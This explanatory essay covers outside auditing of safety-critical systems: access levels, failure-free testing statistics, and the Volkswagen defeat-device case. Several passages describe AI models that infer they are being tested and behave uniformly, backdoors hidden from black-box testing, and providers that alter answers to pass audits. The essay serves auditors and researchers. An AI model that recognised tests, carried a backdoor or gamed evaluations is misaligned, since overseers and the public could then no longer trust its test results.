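# What outsiders can learn about a safety-critical AI system when its developer withholds the internals

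## The question and the kinds of access an outsider can have

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as car brakes or the software that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. The companies that develop these systems usually keep the internals private. Internals are whatever the developer can see and an outsider cannot, including code, logs, design documents, training data, and the results of internal tests. For an AI model, they also include the weights, which are numbers set during training that the model's behavior depends on.

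Regulators still have to decide whether to permit the system, hospitals whether to buy it, insurers what to charge for covering it, and passengers whether to ride in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the most capable AI systems affect users, insurers, investors and policymakers who have little means to examine them. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm from their policies altogether. An insurer can reasonably do that when the evidence is missing, but a patient in a hospital bed has no similar way to avoid the risk.

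Outsiders have three sources of evidence: testing, incident data and disclosure. Testing from outside can show that a failure exists, but only under conditions the tester thought to try. (The next section covers the statistics of how much a run of clean tests can prove.) Incident data, meaning records of crashes, injuries and malfunctions in real use, can reveal failures that no tester imagined. Calculating a failure rate from these records also requires knowing the exposure, which is the number of miles, flight hours, patients or queries over which the failures occurred. Disclosure, whether to the public or in confidence to a regulator, can reveal causes that outside tests can't, but the developer decides what to include.

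A disclosure can also be accurate but tell a reader almost nothing. OpenAI has written that the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models came from publicly available information, partners, users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a review of what AI developers publish, scored that description zero as an answer to how the company acquired the data.

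### Four kinds of access, and a set of brakes

In May 2018 testers at Consumer Reports, a US consumer magazine, found that Tesla's Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. In Tesla's own tests on the same tires, the car had stopped in 133 feet. The magazine's first stop had taken about 130 feet, but the testers could not repeat it, even after letting the brakes cool overnight, and a second, borrowed car also had long stopping distances. A week after the magazine published its results, Tesla sent new antilock braking software to its cars over the air. When the magazine retested the car, it stopped in 133 feet.

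The magazine's measurements needed only black-box access, the ability to give a system inputs and observe its outputs. The input was a hard press on the brake pedal at a known speed, and the output was the stopping distance.

Gray-box access adds limited internal signals. A tester with gray-box access to the brakes might read the brake pressure and wheel speeds that the controller used during each stop. For a language model, these signals include the probabilities it assigns to possible next words and some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer).

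White-box access is full access. For the brakes, it would mean having the controller's program and calibration values, and being free to run the program on a bench and alter it. For an AI model, it means having the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). It also includes being able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

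*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a system was built and is used: documents, data, internal evaluations and conversations with staff. For the Model 3, this might have meant Tesla's brake test records and a conversation with the engineers who chose the calibration.

Black-, gray- and white-box access are degrees of access to the system itself, while outside-the-box access provides other information, such as the developer's documents. An auditor with only the documents cannot run any tests, and one with only the weights can run almost any test but may not know how the developer chose the training data. Casper and colleagues therefore argue for giving auditors both.

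Authors draw the boundaries slightly differently. Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box, which makes sense for an AI model, where much of the code is used to produce the model. In a brake controller, the code itself operates the brakes, so reading it is white-box access. Authors also differ on a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers. Brundage and colleagues treat seeing it as gray-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also propose graded access levels for AI models in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, but they allow that a black-box evaluator may sometimes see the chain of thought. A reader who learns that evaluators "had black-box access" should therefore still check what they could see.

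Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators of leading AI models had only black-box access at the end of 2025, but exceptions are becoming more common. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Four questions that need different evidence

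"Is it safe?" combines several questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another. The example of the brakes shows the differences fairly well.

**Does a failure exist?** A few repeatable long stops are enough to show that it does, and observing them takes only black-box access. A clean result is much weaker evidence that there is no failure. CleanTechnica's *Edmunds Confirms Tesla Model 3 Braking Distances Have Improved* (2018) reports that the car-review company Edmunds measured 133 feet for its own Model 3 on the old software. A buyer who had seen only that test would have had no reason to suspect a failure.

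Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. From outside, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a slant. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier on the model's internal representations and see whether it can tell the two kinds of user apart. If it can't, the model probably isn't carrying the information it would need to pander in this way. This is evidence that a failure is absent, the kind black-box testing has most trouble providing, but it isn't proof because the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

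Track tests could not show how often the Model 3 needed too much distance to stop. Consumer Reports had two cars. Car and Driver had also seen inconsistent stops, including one of 196 feet from 70 miles per hour, but three groups of testers with a handful of cars could not establish a rate. That would require the number of overlong stops and the total number of hard stops across all Model 3s on the road, figures that only Tesla could have had.

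**What caused the long stops?** Jake Fisher, who ran car testing at Consumer Reports, reasoned that a car that had once stopped in 130 feet was mechanically able to do so, and that a software change might make the short stops consistent. This was a good inference from black-box evidence, and the retest supported it. The diagnosis came from Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, told the magazine that engineers attributed the long stops to calibration issues in the braking control system (Consumer Reports, *Tesla Model 3 braking*, 2018). Musk also said that the update should help with "repeated heavy braking events" (Fortune, 2018). A Tesla spokeswoman described the change more loosely, as helping the system adapt to variations in how drivers use the brakes and to different environmental conditions.

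Neither description is precise enough for an outsider to check. The condition that Musk named may or may not explain why Edmunds saw nothing wrong, but the failure to recover after a night's cooling suggests that hot brakes were not the full explanation. If the testers had known the condition beforehand, they could have designed a test for it, and outside-the-box access is largely meant to make such tests possible.

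The retest is good evidence that the developer fixed the problem for that car, on that track, with that version of the software. Edmunds also found an improvement of 10 or 11 feet. But the next update could undo the repair, and nobody would know until somebody tested again. Brundage and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

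Repairs to AI models are also hard to verify from outside. The main repair that black-box findings make possible is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, and Casper and colleagues point out that this can leave the underlying problem in place. A developer that knows the test can also change the model's behavior on the test cases alone. The model passes the retest in either case, so an outsider needs to know what the developer changed to tell whether the underlying problem was fixed.

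The same four questions, about existence, frequency, cause and repair, apply to each of the cases that follow, from diesel engines to language models. Where outsiders could not answer one, it matters which withheld item would have let them.

### Who counts as an outsider

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, classifies those who assess products as first, second or third parties. A first party provides the product. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Under this standard, a consultant whom the provider hires and controls is still a first party, and a consumer organization that tests cars for buyers is a second party.

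Writers on AI audits often use the same words differently. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), for instance, a second party is a contractor working for the developer, and a third party is an organization with no contract with the developer. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some people would call a consultant hired by the developer a third party.

Regulators are just as hard to classify. ISO/IEC counts those that protect consumers as second parties. Raji and colleagues give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example of a third party when it checks a medical AI tool before the tool reaches the market. NIST, the US standards institute, avoided the question in *Learn the Basics* by listing government as a fourth kind of party with its own role.

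Which of these is right matters less than who controls the assessor and what the assessor can see. More independent assessors tend to have less access. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a researcher with the Algorithmic Justice League, says in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that a company's own auditors have a great deal of access and ought to do an excellent job, but that the public never learns what they find. Independent auditors can publish their findings, but *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that they may have only public data to work from.

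A regulator can be as much an outsider as anyone, even when the law gives it independence and the power to demand documents. It works from what the developer submits, and it cannot ask for a test report that it does not know exists. It may also lack the staff to run its own checks. Raji and colleagues found that the FDA, when assessing AI-enabled medical devices, largely deferred to the companies' own benchmarks, which used limited data from past cases. A regulator may also delegate certification to the manufacturer's own employees, and the US aviation regulator relied heavily on this in approving Boeing's 737 MAX.

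Access also doesn't help an official tester who doesn't ask the right question. NIST ran regular tests of commercial face-recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, though nothing in the companies' code prevented it from doing so. It began measuring them after an outside audit, *Gender Shades*, raised the issue. NIST then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

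### Why developers withhold

Developers have real reasons for keeping internals private, and the researchers who want more access concede most of them. The obvious reason is to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that even gray-box access can reveal more than it seems to, because an evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

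Concerns about security and misuse are harder to dismiss, because the public would bear part of the damage. An evaluator who studies a model's safeguards learns how to get around them, and a leak would give that knowledge to others. Some evaluations test a version of the model without its usual refusals, which a malicious evaluator could use to carry out a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues argue for far deeper audits than exist now, but they accept that many safety details should stay confidential. They note that companies already withhold specifics of how someone might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons.

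Access also takes up staff time. Employees have to set up the secure environment, answer the evaluators' questions and supervise the work, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues grant that a company may have few people who know how to do this.

Google argued in 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is partly right. Testing a car on a track is a better way to learn its stopping distance than reading its software, and testing may also be the better way to find out whether a failure exists. The argument is much weaker for finding the cause of a failure or fixing it.

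Most of these reasons weigh more heavily against publishing the internals than against showing them to a few people under legal obligations, in a room the developer controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely read confidential accounts. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers, who may well take more know-how with them than an auditor would. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in other fields, from finance to nursing homes, and found that every one had some way to give auditors access to confidential information.

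Charnock and colleagues add that the developer's reputation could suffer if worrying behavior became public. This differs from the risk of a leaked trade secret or a stolen model, because the developer would be protecting exactly the information a customer or regulator needs. An outsider who is refused access usually cannot tell which of these reasons explains the refusal.

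## How much testing without a failure can prove

If a tester runs a system 300 times and it never fails, the tester can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but can't conclude that it is zero.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one trial. The probability that it passes one trial is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

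p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

For 300 trials the exact formula gives 0.99% and the rule gives 1%. For a million trials both give about 3 in a million. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million queries a day could fail 300 times a day. Medical researchers face the same problem when a clinical trial records no complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that observing no events does not show that there is no risk.

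"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound. A system that fails once in 300 trials on average would still pass 300 in a row 37% of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which uses the evidence to update an observer's prior beliefs about the failure rate. For an observer with no useful prior beliefs, a month without a failure leaves a 50% chance of a failure in the next month, so it gives little assurance about a system that has to run for years.

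### Test miles and deaths on the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organization RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to do this. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

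Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a tester can bound their rates in fewer miles. Showing that a system matches the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing the same for reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles without a crash.

All of these figures apply only if there are no failures. After a single death, the cars would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim about fatalities. Showing that they are safer than human drivers would be even harder. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, they would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the same 100 cars 518 years.

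A larger fleet could drive the same required miles in fewer years. Two thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But a fleet that large would probably already be carrying passengers, so the public would bear the risk of the test. Real fleets also have crashes, and comparing their safety with that of human drivers then depends on the quality of the crash reports and mileage figures.

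### One failure in a billion hours

The usual target for a critical system on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini argue that this target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

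By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate below one per billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, reports a similar result for a slightly different target, a 10^-9 chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

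One possible way around the problem is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another way to reduce the testing needed is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Testers could establish each version's failure rate in a reasonable time and calculate the joint rate from it. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers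 therefore have to check that joint failures are rare enough, which takes about as much testing as checking the whole system.

Faster computers have helped somewhat. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far more operation than before. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones. They also object to readers who took a fixed limit from their work, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the testing budget.

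Aircraft software may well meet the target, but testing alone can't show this before the aircraft enters service. The certification guidelines of the early 1990s therefore set no numerical requirement for software errors and called for good development practice and documentation instead. A regulator that follows this approach depends heavily on the developer's own records.

### What the bound takes for granted

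The 3/n rule holds only if the test inputs are representative of real use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the tester can recognize a failure.

Suppose 1% of a car's real driving is in heavy snow, and its software always fails there. Its failure rate is at least 1%, even after a million trials on dry roads without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to the other. The developer can learn from its usage logs how much of the driving is in snow, but an outsider usually has to guess.

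Another error is to count repeated trials as independent. If 300 trials consist of 30 situations, each run ten times with trivial changes, and the repeats always come out the same way, the tester effectively has 30 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. Near-duplicate prompts can have this effect in tests of a language model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a model infers that it is being tested and follows a single policy for the whole evaluation. Adding other kinds of tests then provides little new evidence, because every answer reflects the same policy.

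A record without failures also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only remedy they see is another long run without failures. Customers who reach an AI model over the internet may not even know that the version has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks, over more than four months, of 189 connections to language models offered by ten companies. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, where customers might expect more stability. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details.

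Outsiders can at least watch for such updates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses inputs on which a model is almost evenly split between two outputs, so that even a tiny change to the model shifts its answers. This black-box method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one. It can reveal that something changed, but the tester still has to repeat the safety tests to learn whether the change matters. A provider may also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that this is hard to spot because honest providers also adjust settings that alter a model's answers, so a difference from the expected output proves little. Its method looks for individual responses that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to give.

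Finally, a tester can count only the failures that somebody notices. If a tester recognizes one failure in ten, 300 trials with no recognized failures put an upper bound of about 10% on the true failure rate. A tester can easily recognize an excessive stopping distance with a tape measure, but may miss a wrong dose in plausible medical advice. The count also depends on the grading standard, since a strict grader will find more failures than a lenient one in the same answers.

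One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, agrees that these assumptions are normally wrong but still recommends the calculation because it gives the best case. If the evidence is too thin even when every assumption holds, the safety claim is certainly too strong.

### Finding a failure and showing its absence

As with the Model 3's brakes, a failed test can prove that a failure exists, provided the test equipment was not at fault, but passed tests only put an upper limit on how often it occurs under the test conditions. Butler and Finelli wrote of experiments on models of highly reliable software that "negative results are possible, but never positive results."

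A single failure is weak evidence of how often a system fails. If a system fails once in 300 representative trials, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

Testers who only want to find failures do better by testing the kinds of query they expect to cause them. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary query in a million, but on one in ten queries of a particular kind. Random testing would need about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A tester who guessed the right kind would need 29. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, takes this further by having people or programs search for inputs that make the system misbehave.

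This method is faster, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails in use. The tester in the example learns that the model fails on 10% of a certain kind of query. To work out the overall rate, the tester would also need to know how often users send such queries, and that number is in the developer's logs. A red-teaming result with no failures is also hard to interpret, because the system may be safe or the tester may not have been imaginative enough to find its failures.

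*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* has a theorem about evaluations made up of roughly independent trials. For any maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a result with no failures can't be informative evidence of safety, however diverse the prompts. The most important open question, according to the paper, is how much a tester could gain by adapting each prompt to the previous answers.

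The failures a tester has already found give some evidence about those not yet found. If many kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, there are probably more to come. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the total probability of the kinds of failure not yet seen, which stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The paper reports 1,000 simulated evaluations that drew sessions at random from a collection of 4,961 recorded sessions, for which the true probability could be calculated. An outsider testing a real product this way would need a representative sample of its use, which again usually means the developer's data.

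### Failures with a rare trigger

Some failures occur only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is one specific string of 20 letters, a random string of that length has about one chance in 2 × 10^28 of matching it. The 3/n bound remains correct, because the failure almost never happens in ordinary use. But someone who knows the trigger can cause the failure every time, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger.

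A backdoor is a hidden mechanism of this kind that somebody planted deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a slight change to their details that guarantees approval. The bank would test the model's accuracy and find nothing wrong.

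"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that assigns inputs to categories) so that black-box testing can't detect it. Even if the tester can query both the original and the backdoored version, finding a single input on which they differ is computationally infeasible. The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and doesn't hold the secret key, and that secure digital signatures exist. Much of internet security already relies on such signatures, so the result is hard to dismiss. It shows that these backdoors are possible, not that any developer has planted one. It also doesn't show whether someone who could read the weights would find the backdoor.

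Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a narrower result, that with certain training methods a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The proof covers two fairly simple types of model and rests on more specialized assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. They leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some reassurance about a different attacker, who can affect a model only through the labels on its training examples. A defender with white-box access and as many labeled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can rerun the training procedure and reconstruct the rule the model learned for recognizing the trigger. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

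This helps a developer worried about contaminated data more than it helps an outsider worried about the developer. The proof doesn't cover backdoors that a developer can create by setting the weights directly. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which someone who suspects a backdoor but hasn't seen it work doesn't have.

### When the developer can change the answers

A developer that knows which queries come from an auditor can interfere during the test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up.

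A provider can sometimes pass an audit by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends 200 queries from each of two groups and compares how often the groups get a favorable decision. If the gap is one percentage point above the permitted limit, the provider can pass by changing two answers.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's questions from the provider. The provider has to answer a much larger set, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. With 2,000 candidate questions, changing about 220 answers is enough, by their formula, for the provider to be 95% sure of passing. Fewer changes may also be enough, because the formula doesn't give the minimum. To catch the changes, the auditor also needs some questions with known true answers. In the experiments, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection,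 but the chance stayed very small when one group made up only about 8% of the data.

The auditor has to keep those known answers private. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that if a platform knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. A platform can therefore easily fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset.

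A developer can also manipulate a model and then give the auditor the same version as everybody else. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to do this. The developer can edit a trained model's parameters to reverse one person's decision without changing the other tested decisions. It can also train many reasonable models and keep whichever gives the answer it wants. On four standard datasets, including ones on loan applications and rearrests, they could reverse the decision for all but one of the people they tested, targeting one person at a time and keeping the model's overall error within 1% of the original.

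Whether an auditor would notice depends on the auditor's access. The assessment in the table assumes that developers will describe their methods vaguely but won't lie outright.

| What the auditor has | Edited parameters | Model chosen for its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Also black-box testing | Missed | Missed |
| Also training data and code | Caught | Missed |
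| Also a plan registered before training | Caught | Caught |

An auditor who has the training data and code can detect an edit to the model by seeing the step that made it, but can't detect that the developer chose the model from several. The chosen model does come from the disclosed code and data. To detect the choice, the auditor needs a plan that the developer committed to before training began, and an auditor who arrives after the model is finished can't obtain one.

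## Volkswagen diesels: an outside test that caught hidden software

From model year 2009 on, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Regulators certified the cars year after year. The problem came to light because a team at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with measuring instruments on board. The contract for this work was worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The case is one of the best arguments for black-box testing, although the team never saw the software and suggested only technical causes for what it had measured.

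### The official test and how the software recognized it

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year of a car. To get one, it submits results from tests on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. During the test, a driver follows a published speed profile. The main one, the FTP-75, simulates 11 miles of city driving and takes about 31 minutes. The cars in this case were allowed to emit at most 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to ozone pollution.

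Publishing the profile makes the test fair and lets anyone repeat it. But the profile also fixes how far the car will have traveled at each moment, and Volkswagen used this to detect the test. Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the method from the engine software in *How They Did It* (2017). The engine's control unit compared the distance traveled over time with upper and lower limits for up to seven stored profiles. The car started in test mode. Once it had gone outside the limits of every profile, the software switched to settings that let more NOx through.

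A car that mistakenly stayed in test mode on the road only ran cleaner than Volkswagen intended, though this put more stress on the exhaust system. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, some cars developed hardware failures in 2012, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. The engineers switched the mode in which the cars started and added a check for movement of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer.

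The cars had the equipment to clean their exhaust, but using it fully had drawbacks for the owner. One type of NOx filter, a storage trap, has to be purged every few minutes with a fuel-rich mixture, which wastes fuel and produces soot. The alternative is to inject a urea solution into the exhaust, but using more of it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

### Three cars on California roads

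The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned the study after European researchers found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) calls the three test cars A, B and C, and Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner. They scanned all three for fault codes and found nothing wrong.

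The Jetta had a storage trap, and the other two used urea. All three were certified to the same NOx limit. The instruments sampled the exhaust continuously as the cars drove as many as five routes, most of them at least twice. The table gives average NOx emissions as multiples of the limit, calculated from the study's figures.

| Where the car was driven | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
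| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Downtown Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Downtown San Diego | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| Downtown San Francisco | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |
| FTP-75 in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, tested the two Volkswagens in the laboratory on its own dynamometer, and both passed easily.

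Faulty instruments could not explain the difference between the road and laboratory results, which was a factor of 20 or more. When the team measured the Passat in CARB's laboratory with both sets of equipment, the NOx results for the full test differed by less than 20%. Engine temperature should have made emissions lower on the road, because the road tests began with a warm engine, whereas the FTP-75 begins with a cold one, when the emission controls work poorly.

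The driving was not especially unusual either. The downtown Los Angeles route followed nearly the same streets that engineers had used to design the FTP, yet the Jetta emitted 23 times the limit there. The BMW stayed fairly close to the limit on most of the same roads, so a diesel car could come close to meeting the limit in traffic.

### Why changing the conditions worked

The software could recognize a laboratory test only by matching the car's movements to a known profile. Driving in real traffic didn't match, but a different laboratory test might have. CARB also ran the Passat on the US06, a profile with faster driving and harder acceleration, and its NOx emissions were about 97% below the limit in a run without a soot-filter cleaning. Contag and colleagues later found Volkswagen software that checked for the US06 as well.

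Even on the road, the results depended on driving conditions. Thompson and colleagues also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometers, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches of highway with cruise control set to about 120 kilometers per hour, so a test done only on those stretches would have missed the problem.

The testers also had a physical quantity to measure and a legal limit to compare it with. US rules required cars like these to meet the limit only in laboratory tests, so exceeding it on the road was not in itself a violation. But a car that emitted 35 times the limit on the road still needed an explanation.

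The team didn't need Volkswagen's permission to get the cars, and the company had no opportunity to change the results. By its own account, it learned of them around March 2014, after the driving was over. The method would still have failed if the software could recognize the portable instruments. AI models that recognize tests raise a similar worry.

### What the road tests could not show

Thompson and colleagues had found a reliable discrepancy but could not see its cause. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be injecting less urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. They also took the laboratory results as further confirmation that both Volkswagens were working as intended, which was true in the sense that the hidden software was designed to produce those results.

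High emissions on the road do not prove that anyone cheated. US law prohibits a "defeat device", a feature that weakens the emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, which can include protecting the engine from damage. The BMW emitted almost ten times the limit on the mountain road, and outsiders could not tell whether this came from a legitimate engineering choice, a weak design or cheating.

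The study limited its conclusions to the three cars, which was right because the team could not tell whether a worn part or software was the cause. A worn part might not have affected the next Jetta, but software would have made every Jetta with the same version behave the same way. The results were therefore stronger evidence about other cars than a sample of three would normally provide.

### Eighteen months of explanations

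CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the results. According to the Department of Justice statement, the company formed a task force to answer the regulators, and supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. In April 2014 the task force briefed a supervisor on the fine the company could face for each car if regulators found out. Through the first half of 2015, Volkswagen offered explanations and proposed software and hardware repairs without revealing the real cause. It also told regulators and customers that a 2014 update would improve the cars, but the update included the steering-wheel check, which made the defeat device more precise.

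CARB responded with increasingly specific questions and more tests of its own, so any explanation Volkswagen offered had to fit the new measurements as well as the old ones. The agencies also controlled the certificates Volkswagen needed to sell each new model year. The EPA did not certify cars with defeat devices, so an unexplained discrepancy threatened future sales. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device, after the two agencies demanded an explanation. The university team could publish its measurements, but it had no control over certification.

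Proof of intent came from Volkswagen's internal records and the criminal investigation. The statement of facts describes a meeting in November 2006 where employees explained the device to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. Although some engineers had objected to the device, the supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

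Volkswagen withheld information that the law already required and that would have settled the matter at the start. Each application for a certificate had to describe and justify any feature that changed how the emission controls worked. Volkswagen's staff described the emission system to regulators in detail but left out the software that did this. More disclosure rules of the same kind would not have helped unless somebody could check the answers.

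### What the firmware added

Contag and colleagues had no help from Volkswagen either. They took firmware (the software stored in the engine's control unit) from the company's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. The enthusiasts also traded technical documents bearing the copyright of Bosch, which supplied the control unit. The researchers couldn't be certain these documents were authentic, but they checked that key parts matched the code.

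In the documents, the signal that switched the car between modes was called the "acoustic condition". An inspector who wasn't already suspicious could easily have read past it. Volkswagen's engineers knew the name was misleading. In an email of May 2006, one of them warned that the acoustic function was pure "cycle-beating", the industry's term for gaming a test, and could not be used in that form.

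To search for the device on a larger scale, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that looked for code that compared distance traveled with pairs of stored limits. It flagged 406 of 926 firmware images, spanning eight years. In 247 of them, the researchers confirmed that the test signal affected the settings for recirculating exhaust gas, one of the main ways to reduce NOx. The rest are better described as containing potential defeat devices, since the program did not confirm how the code affected the engine.

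The analysis also gave evidence, which road tests could not have provided, of how the device developed and who created it. Documents from 2005 and 2006 show no stored test profiles, those from 2007 show five, and by 2009 there were seven. The steering-wheel check appears in Passat firmware dated December 2014, months after CARB had begun asking questions. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code. They concluded that Bosch had created the mechanism and that Volkswagen had enabled it by choosing the settings.

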